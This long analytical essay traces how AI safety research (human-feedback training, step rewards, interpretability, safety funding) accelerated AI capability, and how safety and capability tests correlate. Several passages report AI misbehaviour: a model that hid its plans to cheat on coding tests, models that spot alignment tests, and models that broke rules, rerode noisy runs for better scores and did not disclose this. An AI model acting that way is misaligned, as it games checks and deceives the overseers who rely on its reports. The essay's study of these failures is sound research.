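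One of his examples links a weapon to a civilian technology. In 1854, during the Crimean War, Henry Bessemer designed a gun that fired a heavy, elongated projectile. He concluded that cast-iron guns were too weak to fire it safely and began looking for a better metal. Less than three weeks after the gun's trials, he applied for a patent on improvements in making iron and steel, and his search led to the Bessemer process for making cheap steel. Anyone who knew the gun's weakness could have predicted a search for stronger metal, but it would have been much harder to predict that the metal would be most useful for railways.

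Rosenberg was later more pessimistic about forecasting, arguing in his 1990s essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that an invention's uses often depend on other inventions that nobody has made yet. Lawyers at Bell Laboratories were at first reluctant to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephones. It became valuable for carrying calls only after glassmakers produced very clear optical fibres in 1970, and the first transatlantic telephone cable to use them opened in 1988.

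Both arguments can be right, because they apply at different stages. A weak point is visible once most of a system exists. In 1996, for example, ransomware lacked only a safe way to collect ransoms. Someone could have watched for an untraceable payment system, though not predicted when it would appear. When gamers began buying graphics chips in the 1990s, modern AI still lacked far more, including convenient programming tools, very large collections of labelled images and good evidence that large neural networks would work.

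Funders may therefore find it more practical to list the parts a dangerous technology still lacks, and watch for them, than to guess when the technology will arrive. The scientists who warned about mirror life took this approach when they asked governments to consider controls on a few enabling technologies.

### Warnings that came to nothing

People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with different endings for different groups. Each group rated its ending as more likely than people who had read no ending did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Relying on warnings dated before the outcome reduces this hindsight bias.

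A list of cases where one technology accelerated another leaves out the warnings about links that never formed. *The Shock of the Old*, by the historian David Edgerton, similarly criticises histories of invention for following the few technologies that later became important, when most inventions are never used.

Warnings that one technology could advance a riskier one are easy to find. In 1977 the physicist Barry Casper warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that lasers could open a new path to nuclear weapons by making uranium easier to enrich. Several countries have experimented with laser enrichment, but none is known to have built a bomb with uranium enriched this way. In 2000 Japan restricted exports of the PlayStation 2 games console because its graphics hardware might help to guide missiles. No missile is known to have used one, though games hardware did turn out to have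 other serious uses.

The value of a warning depends heavily on how many other warnings are false alarms. Suppose specialists warn about 200 links, and ten dangerous links appear, eight of which they had predicted. A historian who studies the ten will find that specialists foresaw 80 per cent of them, but a warning that reaches a funder has only a 4 per cent chance of being correct. That may be enough to justify a cheap precaution, such as keeping backups, but probably not to end a useful research programme unless the possible harm is extreme. Nobody has counted how many warnings specialists have actually made.

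Some forecasts that did not come true were still good ones. In 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 unless governments prevented it. There were about seven, probably in part because governments acted. Vanston, a forecasting consultant, writes that the best forecasts often fail because decision-makers act on them, and the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. This argument is fair, but forecasters who were simply wrong can also use it to excuse their errors.

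### Which links people foresaw

The table lists the links from the case histories in the order of the warnings. It leaves out computers for weapons laboratories and chips for missiles, because the funders in those cases were paying for the weapons themselves.

| Link | Dated warning | Years until the harm or the risky technology | Channel | What the warning got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners to bombers | Groves, 1922 | 13 | Tools, talent, markets | Expected airliners themselves to do the bombing |
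| Nuclear power to weapons | American government report, 1946 | 28, to India's test | Tools, talent | Most countries with reactors never sought a bomb |
| Genetic engineering to Soviet weapons | Lederberg, 1970 | 3 | Tools | Too early to name the technique |
| Quantum computers to code-breaking | Shor, 1994 | Not yet | Tools | Nothing so far |
| Public-key encryption to ransomware | Young and Yung, 1996 | 10 to early cases, 17 to large profits | Tools | Had little on how criminals would collect ransoms |
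| Strong encryption to secret criminal messages | Freeh, 1997 | 10 or more | Tools | Expected the harm much too soon |
| DNA synthesis to a biological attack | Church, 2004 | No known attack | Tools | Too early to judge |
| Graphics chips to modern AI | Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005 | 7 | Markets, tools | Mentioned no danger |
| Virus discovery to weapons | Esvelt, 2022 | Programme cancelled | Tools | Impossible to judge |
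| Mirror-image chemistry to mirror bacteria | 38 scientists, 2024 | Not yet | Tools | Too early to judge |
| AI mathematics to code-breaking | Anthropic, July 2026 | About four months | Tools | Little, but it came too late |

In seven of the 11 cases, the harm or the risky technology has arrived. In all of these except graphics chips, someone had described both the link and the danger beforehand. The warning usually came early enough to be useful, at least seven years ahead in five of the seven cases. So most of these links could be known in advance, at least in outline.

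The timing was much harder to predict than the links themselves. Anthropic correctly expected important weaknesses soon, but Freeh also expected trouble soon and was wrong by a decade or more. Young and Yung explained how ransomware would work but could not say when it would become a business. This fits the finding that experts are better at judging whether something will happen than when.

The precision of forecasts seems to have depended on the channel linking the two technologies. Warnings about shared tools were generally the most precise, because a specialist can examine a published method and work out what else it could do. Young and Yung built a working example, and Shor had a mathematical proof. Links through markets are harder to examine this way. To foresee the effect of video games on AI, someone would have had to predict how many people would buy graphics chips, how much better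 the chips would become as a result, and what researchers in another field would do with them.

Links were also easier to forecast when the danger was already familiar. Armies had used bombers and germ weapons before the warnings about airliners and genetic engineering, and a criminal had tried to hold files to ransom seven years before Young and Yung's paper. Powerful AI had no precedent, and Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about it concerned computers in general.

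Steady progress makes a technology's performance easier to predict, but people still have to notice new uses for it. Sandberg thought people would find it easier to anticipate the effects of technologies that improve in small steps, and computing has the best record in the forecasting studies. But graphics chips improved steadily for years and still produced the link in the table that people foresaw least well.

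These 11 cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most. The links that ran through shared tools also mostly involved familiar dangers, and they came largely from cryptography and biology, where some researchers routinely look for misuse. All 11 are follow-on couplings, so they can't show whether people find precursor couplings easier to foresee.

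## AI safety methods that also made AI more capable

AI safety researchers want AI systems to do what people ask, and customers will pay for systems that do. A safety method can therefore attract money for building more powerful systems even if the method itself doesn't make them more capable. Some safety methods may also increase capability directly. Critics have raised this concern about several technical methods, and about the money and staff that safety-minded people brought to AI companies.

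### Training on human judgements

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually learns to choose those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Someone has to write the rule that calculates the reward, which is easy for a simple game but hard for a task such as cleaning a table. The program may also find a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how a program could learn the reward from people. The researchers worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit funded by donations, and at DeepMind, which Google owned. Their stated motive was partly safety, as they thought that communicating people's real goals to AI systems would help with the mismatch between human values and the systems' goals.

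The researchers tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the clips score *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^*A* ÷ (e^*A* + e^*B*). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The program was then trained to earn high scores from the reward model while people compared new clips. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

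OpenAI later used the method on language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a more obedient model, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. **Imitation.** Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
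2. **A reward model.** The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. This took another 33,000 requests.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model practised writing answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 requests and no further human judgements.

Contractors preferred answers from a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion adjustable weights, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. The full-sized model's reinforcement learning used less than 2 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was "more cost-effective than training larger models", which is also a commercial argument for alignment.

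The training also made the model somewhat worse at translation and reading comprehension at first, a loss that safety researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training, because they feared that companies would not adopt a safety method that made their products worse. This safety work probably contributed to more powerful AI mainly through the market, because human feedback made existing abilities much easier to sell.

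### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. It gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months. By 2026, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a standard stage of training, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, presents it as one.

In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who had led some of this work at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that researchers needed to try the simple method before they could work on harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well commercially, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered to their business. He also worried that if nobody made language models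 useful, people would underestimate them for longer, and progress might then be faster and more abrupt.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other company that had set up its own version. He guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano replied that the free chat interface and a better underlying model mattered more, and that another team at OpenAI would have built something as good.

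Christiano and Habryka's estimates of the effect were closer than their argument suggests. Christiano thought that cancelling the release of ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by a few days.

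OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from 2022, learned by imitation, and its successor from the same year, text-davinci-003, also used reinforcement learning. Christiano saw only a modest improvement in the newer model. But the older model had imitated the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much human feedback helped overall.

Later evidence also gives Christiano some support. In May 2023 researchers at Meta published LIMA, a model that learned to answer questions by imitating just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 per cent of cases. However, the two were built from different language models, and ChatGPT was already available as an example of a good chatbot.

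Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by early 2022 without using RLHF, so the method was not essential for building one. But Google was reluctant to release LaMDA widely. Habryka thought the main value of RLHF was preventing the offensive or bizarre answers that embarrass a company. As evidence he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed had not been trained with RLHF and which threatened and insulted some users in February 2023. Other commenters thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

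RLHF probably started the chatbot boom several months early. Its effect on the arrival of more powerful AI must be smaller, because companies also need data centres and chip factories that take years to build. But Christiano and Habryka wrote before most of the boom, and Nvidia's revenue has since grown many times over. Most of that growth would probably have happened anyway, but it is so large that an effect of only a few days is hard to believe. A few weeks to a few months seems more likely.

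The clearest dated warning is *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published about two years before ChatGPT. He expected companies to use research on human preferences mainly to make products that people wanted. He thought progress in alignment would therefore speed up the release of powerful systems and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. He gave preference research one out of ten for usefulness in preventing human extinction. The warning came too late to affect the decision to start the work in 2017, but OpenAI could still have kept the method out of its products.

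### Rewarding correct reasoning

A language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and rewarding only the answer may reinforce that reasoning. Some safety researchers therefore proposed rewarding each correct step, partly so that people could follow how a model reached its answer and notice if it was deceiving them.

The DeepMind paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school arithmetic problems. Training on final answers alone cut the share of wrong answers from 41.5 to 23.5 per cent, but about 20 per cent of that model's correct answers still came with mistakes in the reasoning. The best methods reduced this to below 4 per cent, and they needed either feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate it.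 The two kinds of feedback produced similar numbers of correct answers, so at this stage the benefit of feedback on the steps was mainly better reasoning.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, reported a gain in correct answers as well. The researchers paid people to label 800,000 steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied these chances to score the whole solution. When they used this model to pick the best of many attempts at each problem, the chosen answer was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. They called this a "negative alignment tax", because the safer method also worked better, and hoped it would encourage others to adopt the method.

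OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. It works through a problem at length before answering, a skill it learned through reinforcement learning. The published evidence on reasoning models in general suggests that o1 did not descend directly from the safety research.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in detail when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It rewarded an experimental version, R1-Zero, only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent during training. DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual reasoning steps in an earlier mathematics model and found that it helped a little. It decided against step rewards for R1 because steps are hard to define and expensive to label in sufficient numbers,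 and because a model can easily exploit a flawed judge of its reasoning. Moonshot, another Chinese company, reported the same month that it had also trained its Kimi k1.5 model without step rewards.

These models therefore derive more from the approach that Uesato and colleagues considered less safe. That approach did not depend on safety research either, since Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google had already published a version of it in 2022 to improve reasoning.

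OpenAI has not explained how it rewarded o1, so step-by-step feedback may have played a larger part in that model. The research's influence through the people who did it is easier to document. Lightman, Kosaraju and their co-author Karl Cobbe all appear on OpenAI's list of o1's foundational contributors. Their earlier work must have taught them a lot about training models to reason, even if OpenAI later rewarded only final answers. But DeepSeek reached similar results four months after o1 with a simple published method, so the safety research probably brought reasoning models forward by a few months at most.

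Critch's 2020 warning covered this research only as part of alignment in general. Lightman and colleagues described the link to capability more precisely, but they presented it as a benefit, much as the 2005 paper on graphics chips had done.

Researchers still use step rewards for narrower purposes. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a model that sometimes found enough evidence to answer but then refused, so its developers added a reward for reasoning that matched the final decision. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines a score for each step with a prediction of whether the finished solution will be correct.

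A 2025 experiment partly weakened the safety case for judging a model's reasoning. Bowen Baker, who also worked on the OpenAI study, and his colleagues penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tests. The model learned to hide the plan and kept cheating. Checking the correctness of mathematical steps is a different task, but the result shows that rewarding reasoning for looking good can make it more misleading.

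### Studying the inside of models

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its answers. Many of them hope to detect dangerous plans or false statements that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. Critch rated this research eight out of ten for preventing extinction, but predicted that during the 2020s companies would use it to develop their products faster.

The best-documented case began with a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. They examined "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley", for example, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. The researchers argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

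Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford used a test based on induction heads to design a new kind of language model, H3. They wanted an alternative to the transformer, the standard design, whose computation grows steeply with the length of the text. Earlier alternatives had done badly on the test, so they added components that could store one word and compare it with later ones. A hybrid of H3 and a transformer predicted ordinary text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

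Dao and Albert Gu built on H3 in their 2023 design, Mamba. In 2025 IBM and Nvidia released language models that combine transformer layers with layers from the Mamba family, which lets the models handle long texts with less memory. A shared method clearly links interpretability research to these models, but interpretability was only one contributor. The Stanford team also used an older memory test from outside safety research, and might have found the same weakness with that test alone.

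Other researchers study the inside of models to make them work better, without a safety motive. In 2023 a team led by Guangxuan Xiao at MIT noticed that language models give a lot of attention to the first few words of a text, even when those words are unimportant. Keeping these words in memory let a model handle very long texts without failing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have an adjustable setting that lets them attend to nothing instead.

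By 2026, researchers were also using interpretability to train some models. In February, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported a method that detects signs inside a model that it is making something up, and uses them to set the reward in reinforcement learning. This training, together with a system that checks answers as the model writes them, made Google's Gemma 3 model 58 per cent less likely to invent facts. Its scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Both customers and people worried about AI systems that mislead would value such a model more.

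So Critch's forecast has come true, but only on a small scale so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage. But the month before, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had cut back its work on a popular technique because simpler tools did better at practical tasks. Most leading models are still transformers trained without much help from interpretability, so interpretability research has probably brought powerful AI forward by weeks at most.

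### Copying the brain

Brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a copy of it as software. A copy of a decent person might be safer than an AI designed by programmers, because it would start with human values. But emulation was also Bostrom's main example of a coupling, because engineers might use some of the brain's methods to build a brain-inspired AI long before they could copy a whole brain. He thought such an AI would be especially dangerous because it would be hard to understand and would lack a person's values. The link is close to a precursor coupling, although brain-inspired AI would be a likely result of work on emulation and not a necessary step towards it.

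Even if brain emulation succeeded, people or emulations would probably go on to build a more powerful artificial system, so the world would face a second risky transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's argument, promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that people could control AI without it, and who worries less about brain-inspired AI and the second transition.

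Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, thought emulations would make the second transition safer. Copies of able and ethical people could work on AI safety, perhaps a thousand times faster than the originals. To get around Bostrom's objection, Eth proposed funding tools that help emulation more than they help brain-inspired AI.

Eth proposed nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that could record activity inside the connections between living brain cells. Brain-inspired AI needs a general understanding of how the brain works, whereas brain emulation needs very precise detail. Eth argued that researchers were unlikely to get that detail without such probes.

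The argument is reasonable, but the probes would also teach neuroscientists how the brain works, as Eth acknowledged. Suppose emulation is 40 years away and brain-inspired AI is 20. Probes that brought emulation forward by 15 years and brain-inspired AI by five would speed up emulation three times as much, yet brain-inspired AI would still arrive ten years before emulation. To change the order, a funder would need a tool that favored emulation far more strongly.

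The European Union's Human Brain Project was a partial test of Bostrom's fear that funding brain simulation would advance brain-inspired machines. The project began in 2013, aimed to simulate a human brain, and cost about €600 million over ten years. Some of the money did advance these machines by paying for brain-inspired computers in Manchester and Heidelberg, but they didn't lead to powerful AI.

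Brain emulation is still a long way off. In 2024 scientists published a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, and a simple simulation based on it predicted some of the fly's feeding behaviour. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. The following year, another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing more than 500 million connections. These maps show how cells connect but reveal much less about how strongly they affect each other or how they change as an animal learns.

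Brain-inspired computing has also remained a specialised field. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, but companies don't use such machines to train the leading AI models. Those models are neural networks, which borrow a few old ideas from brain science but owe most of their recent progress to engineering and computing power. Designed AI has overtaken both technologies in Bostrom's warning, so the race he described no longer matters much, though he may have been right about it.

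### Safety money and staff in AI companies

People worried about AI also helped create the companies that now lead the field. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, was an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what a careless company might do with advanced AI. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations as a non-profit. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its influence as a partner, and its director joined OpenAI's board.

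Safety-minded investors mattered even more to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported AI safety, led the next round, of $580 million. Google and Amazon invested only afterwards. The founders were well known and could probably have raised money elsewhere, but perhaps not as much or as quickly.

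Staff may have had a larger effect than money. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, a method for making AI systems obedient. They were also listed first and last on the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, a much more powerful system to use the method on, and then co-founded Anthropic. Christiano thought the argument for harm was stronger for safety-minded people's involvement in training language models than for RLHF.

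Anthropic argues in its defence that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, and that a leading company can influence how others behave. It had a version of Claude ready in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and says it chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In 2023 it published a policy that tied the development of more powerful models to stricter safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. This is some evidence that Anthropic influenced them, although the companies wrote the policies themselves and can change them.

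Critics think the harm from extra competition outweighs these benefits. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that companies will pay for the kinds of safety that make their products acceptable, but not for protection against the dangerous knowledge that even an obedient AI could provide. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he hopes he is wrong. In February 2023, Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for two decades, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI means AI with human-level abilities in every area). Altman credited him with helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

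The influence donors hoped to buy proved fragile. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included people with links to AI safety groups, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of the five leading companies it examined. It also counts more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff across the industry who adjust models' behaviour after their main training. That work includes RLHF, and companies would pay for much of it even if nobody worried about safety.

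In April 2017, within days of the announcement of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, the blogger Ben Hoffman published an essay called *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that another organisation competing to build advanced AI would intensify the race and leave less time for caution. At the time, nearly all of the grant was unspent and Anthropic did not yet exist.

Nobody can say with confidence how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of this money and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely with each other and with Google, and this competition has probably made all three move faster. But Google invented the transformer and had far more money, so it could have built large language models without either rival. A speedup of a year or more seems plausible, and would be much larger than the effect of RLHF, step rewards or interpretability.

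## Measuring the overlap between AI safety and capability

Christiano and Habryka had to rely on judgement to estimate how much human feedback had sped up the arrival of powerful AI, because nobody had measured how closely safety and capability are linked. Researchers have since measured parts of the link, first by comparing test scores across many models and more recently by having AI systems do research.

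### Turning many tests into one capability score

A company can train a larger model, see its scores on safety tests rise, and advertise this as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which tests make this possible, using 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

The researchers first collected each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most from model to model. This sum, the model's capability score, captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models'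 results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

Spearman's correlation measures how closely the two rankings match. It is 100 per cent if they are the same and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

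This invented example has five models and two capability tests. Principal component analysis gives two positively correlated tests equal weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. The last column shows resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
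|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | −1.5 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | 45 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 40 | −1.0 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 1.0 | 70 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 2.0 | 65 | 50 |

Model D is 10 points above average on both capability tests. Each test has a standard deviation of about 14.1, so D's rescaled result is 0.71 on each, and its capability score is 1.42 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.0. The models rank A, C, B, D, E from least to most capable and A, B, C, E, D from least to most truthful. Model A keeps its rank and the other four each move by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80 per cent. For jailbreak resistance, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so the correlation with capability is −30 per cent.

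### Which safety tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues judged whether a correlation was high by comparing it with the average correlation between pairs of ordinary capability tests, which was 67.5 per cent. A safety test with a correlation that high hardly differs from another capability test. The researchers treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

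| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what most people consider ethical | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Answers that people or AI judges prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 79%, 62% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Avoiding stereotypes and discrimination | CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | 29%, 33% |
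| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

"Safetywashing" reports that around half of the safety tests it examined largely tracked capability. Comparing the safety scores with the amount of computing used to train each model, where this could be estimated, gave similar results. For TruthfulQA, the correlation with computing was 83 per cent.

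Intuition did not reliably predict which safety tests tracked capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern ethics, but ETHICS tests what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI records what it does. Older tests of resistance to misleading text mostly tracked capability, while jailbreak tests did not.

The jailbreak figures are less certain than they look. Even if the 26 models were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 39 per cent, positive or negative, one time in 20. Many of the models came from the same few families, which makes the evidence weaker still. More capable models weren't clearly better at resisting jailbreaks, but the figures don't show that they were worse.

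### What the correlations leave open

The results show that capability helps models pass many safety tests. A funder worried about side effects needs to know whether research aimed at a safety test makes models more capable, which a correlation across models can't show. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA because they have learned more facts, and they would do better even if nobody had ever studied truthfulness. Research can also have side effects that no test reveals. Ren and colleagues left out research on the internal workings of models because it had no established tests, yet one example of it, the study of induction heads, helped engineers design new language models.

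A low correlation doesn't make a test useful either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero. CrowS-Pairs has a low correlation, but Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues found in 2021 that many of its sentence pairs were badly constructed.

The answer can also depend on whether one compares different models or different versions of the same model. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, but the Brier score, a common measure, gives the first an error of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) and the second 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for a measure that isolates the error in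 a model's confidence. The Brier score can still work well for comparing two ways of training the same model. GPQA raises a similar problem. It was meant for experiments on whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, and a model's raw score on it was never supposed to show that the model was safe.

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. This is sensible, but a safety property that improves with capability can still improve too slowly. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says he thinks more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. His graphs illustrate intuitions and contain no data. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory "counterproductive" as a guide to research,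 a much stronger claim than correlations can support.

In 2025, some of the same researchers extended the work with MASK, a test that first elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures the model to contradict them. Across 30 models, the larger ones were more accurate but no more honest, so measuring honesty separately from accuracy removed the link to capability that TruthfulQA had shown.

Repeating the whole analysis on the models of late 2026 would be harder. METR's *Notes*, short research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe a November study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an alignment test looked fake. If more capable models are better at noticing tests and behave well when they do, safety scores will rise with capability even if behaviour outside the tests doesn't improve.

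### AI systems that do safety research

An AI system that can do safety research can probably do capability research too, since both involve reading papers, writing code, training models and comparing results. A funder who pays for an automated safety researcher may therefore also be paying for a tool that can later be used for capability research.

The main worry is that AI will automate capability research before safety research because capability results are easier to check. A computer can measure within minutes whether a small model trains faster or solves more mathematics problems, but there is no agreed way to score whether a model is hiding its goals or whether a theory of alignment is correct. When results can be checked, developers can also train AI systems to produce more of them, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to do this for capability than for safety.

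On the other hand, some ideas for making models more powerful can only be tested in very large training runs, so extra AI researchers would have to wait for computing power. Theoretical safety work needs very little. Measuring capability also gets slower as models improve, because finding out how well a model does week-long tasks can take weeks.

So far, AI has done best on capability problems with a clear score. In one public contest, entrants race to train a small language model to a fixed standard. METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April. Methods from this contest have reached large commercial models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat the record in a similar contest for recognising images. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's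 training after being given a fairly vague instruction.

AI has also done well on safety problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and kept improving its scores on safety tests. The best methods reduced all ten failures significantly, largely preserved general ability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

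This is better evidence about the overlap than a correlation across models, because Chen and colleagues changed the training of a given model and measured both safety and capability. It suggests that developers can fix many known failures without making a model much more or less capable. But if someone replaced the deception test with a mathematics test, the same automated researchers would search for ways to make models better at mathematics.

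Research on a safety problem may still advance capabilities. Researchers at Anthropic had nine automated researchers work in parallel on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Progress on this problem means getting better performance out of the strong model, which a developer with no interest in safety would also want.

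Having a good way to measure results seems to matter more than whether the subject is safety or capability. This is only partly reassuring, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had tests, and many of the hardest safety problems have none.

### Can AI invent a training method?

Capability research also includes open-ended work, and AI has done much worse at it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen SDPO, each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of chip time, but no internet access.

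On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure falls to 15 per cent if we compare results after similar running times and exclude gains made by breaking the rules. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up.

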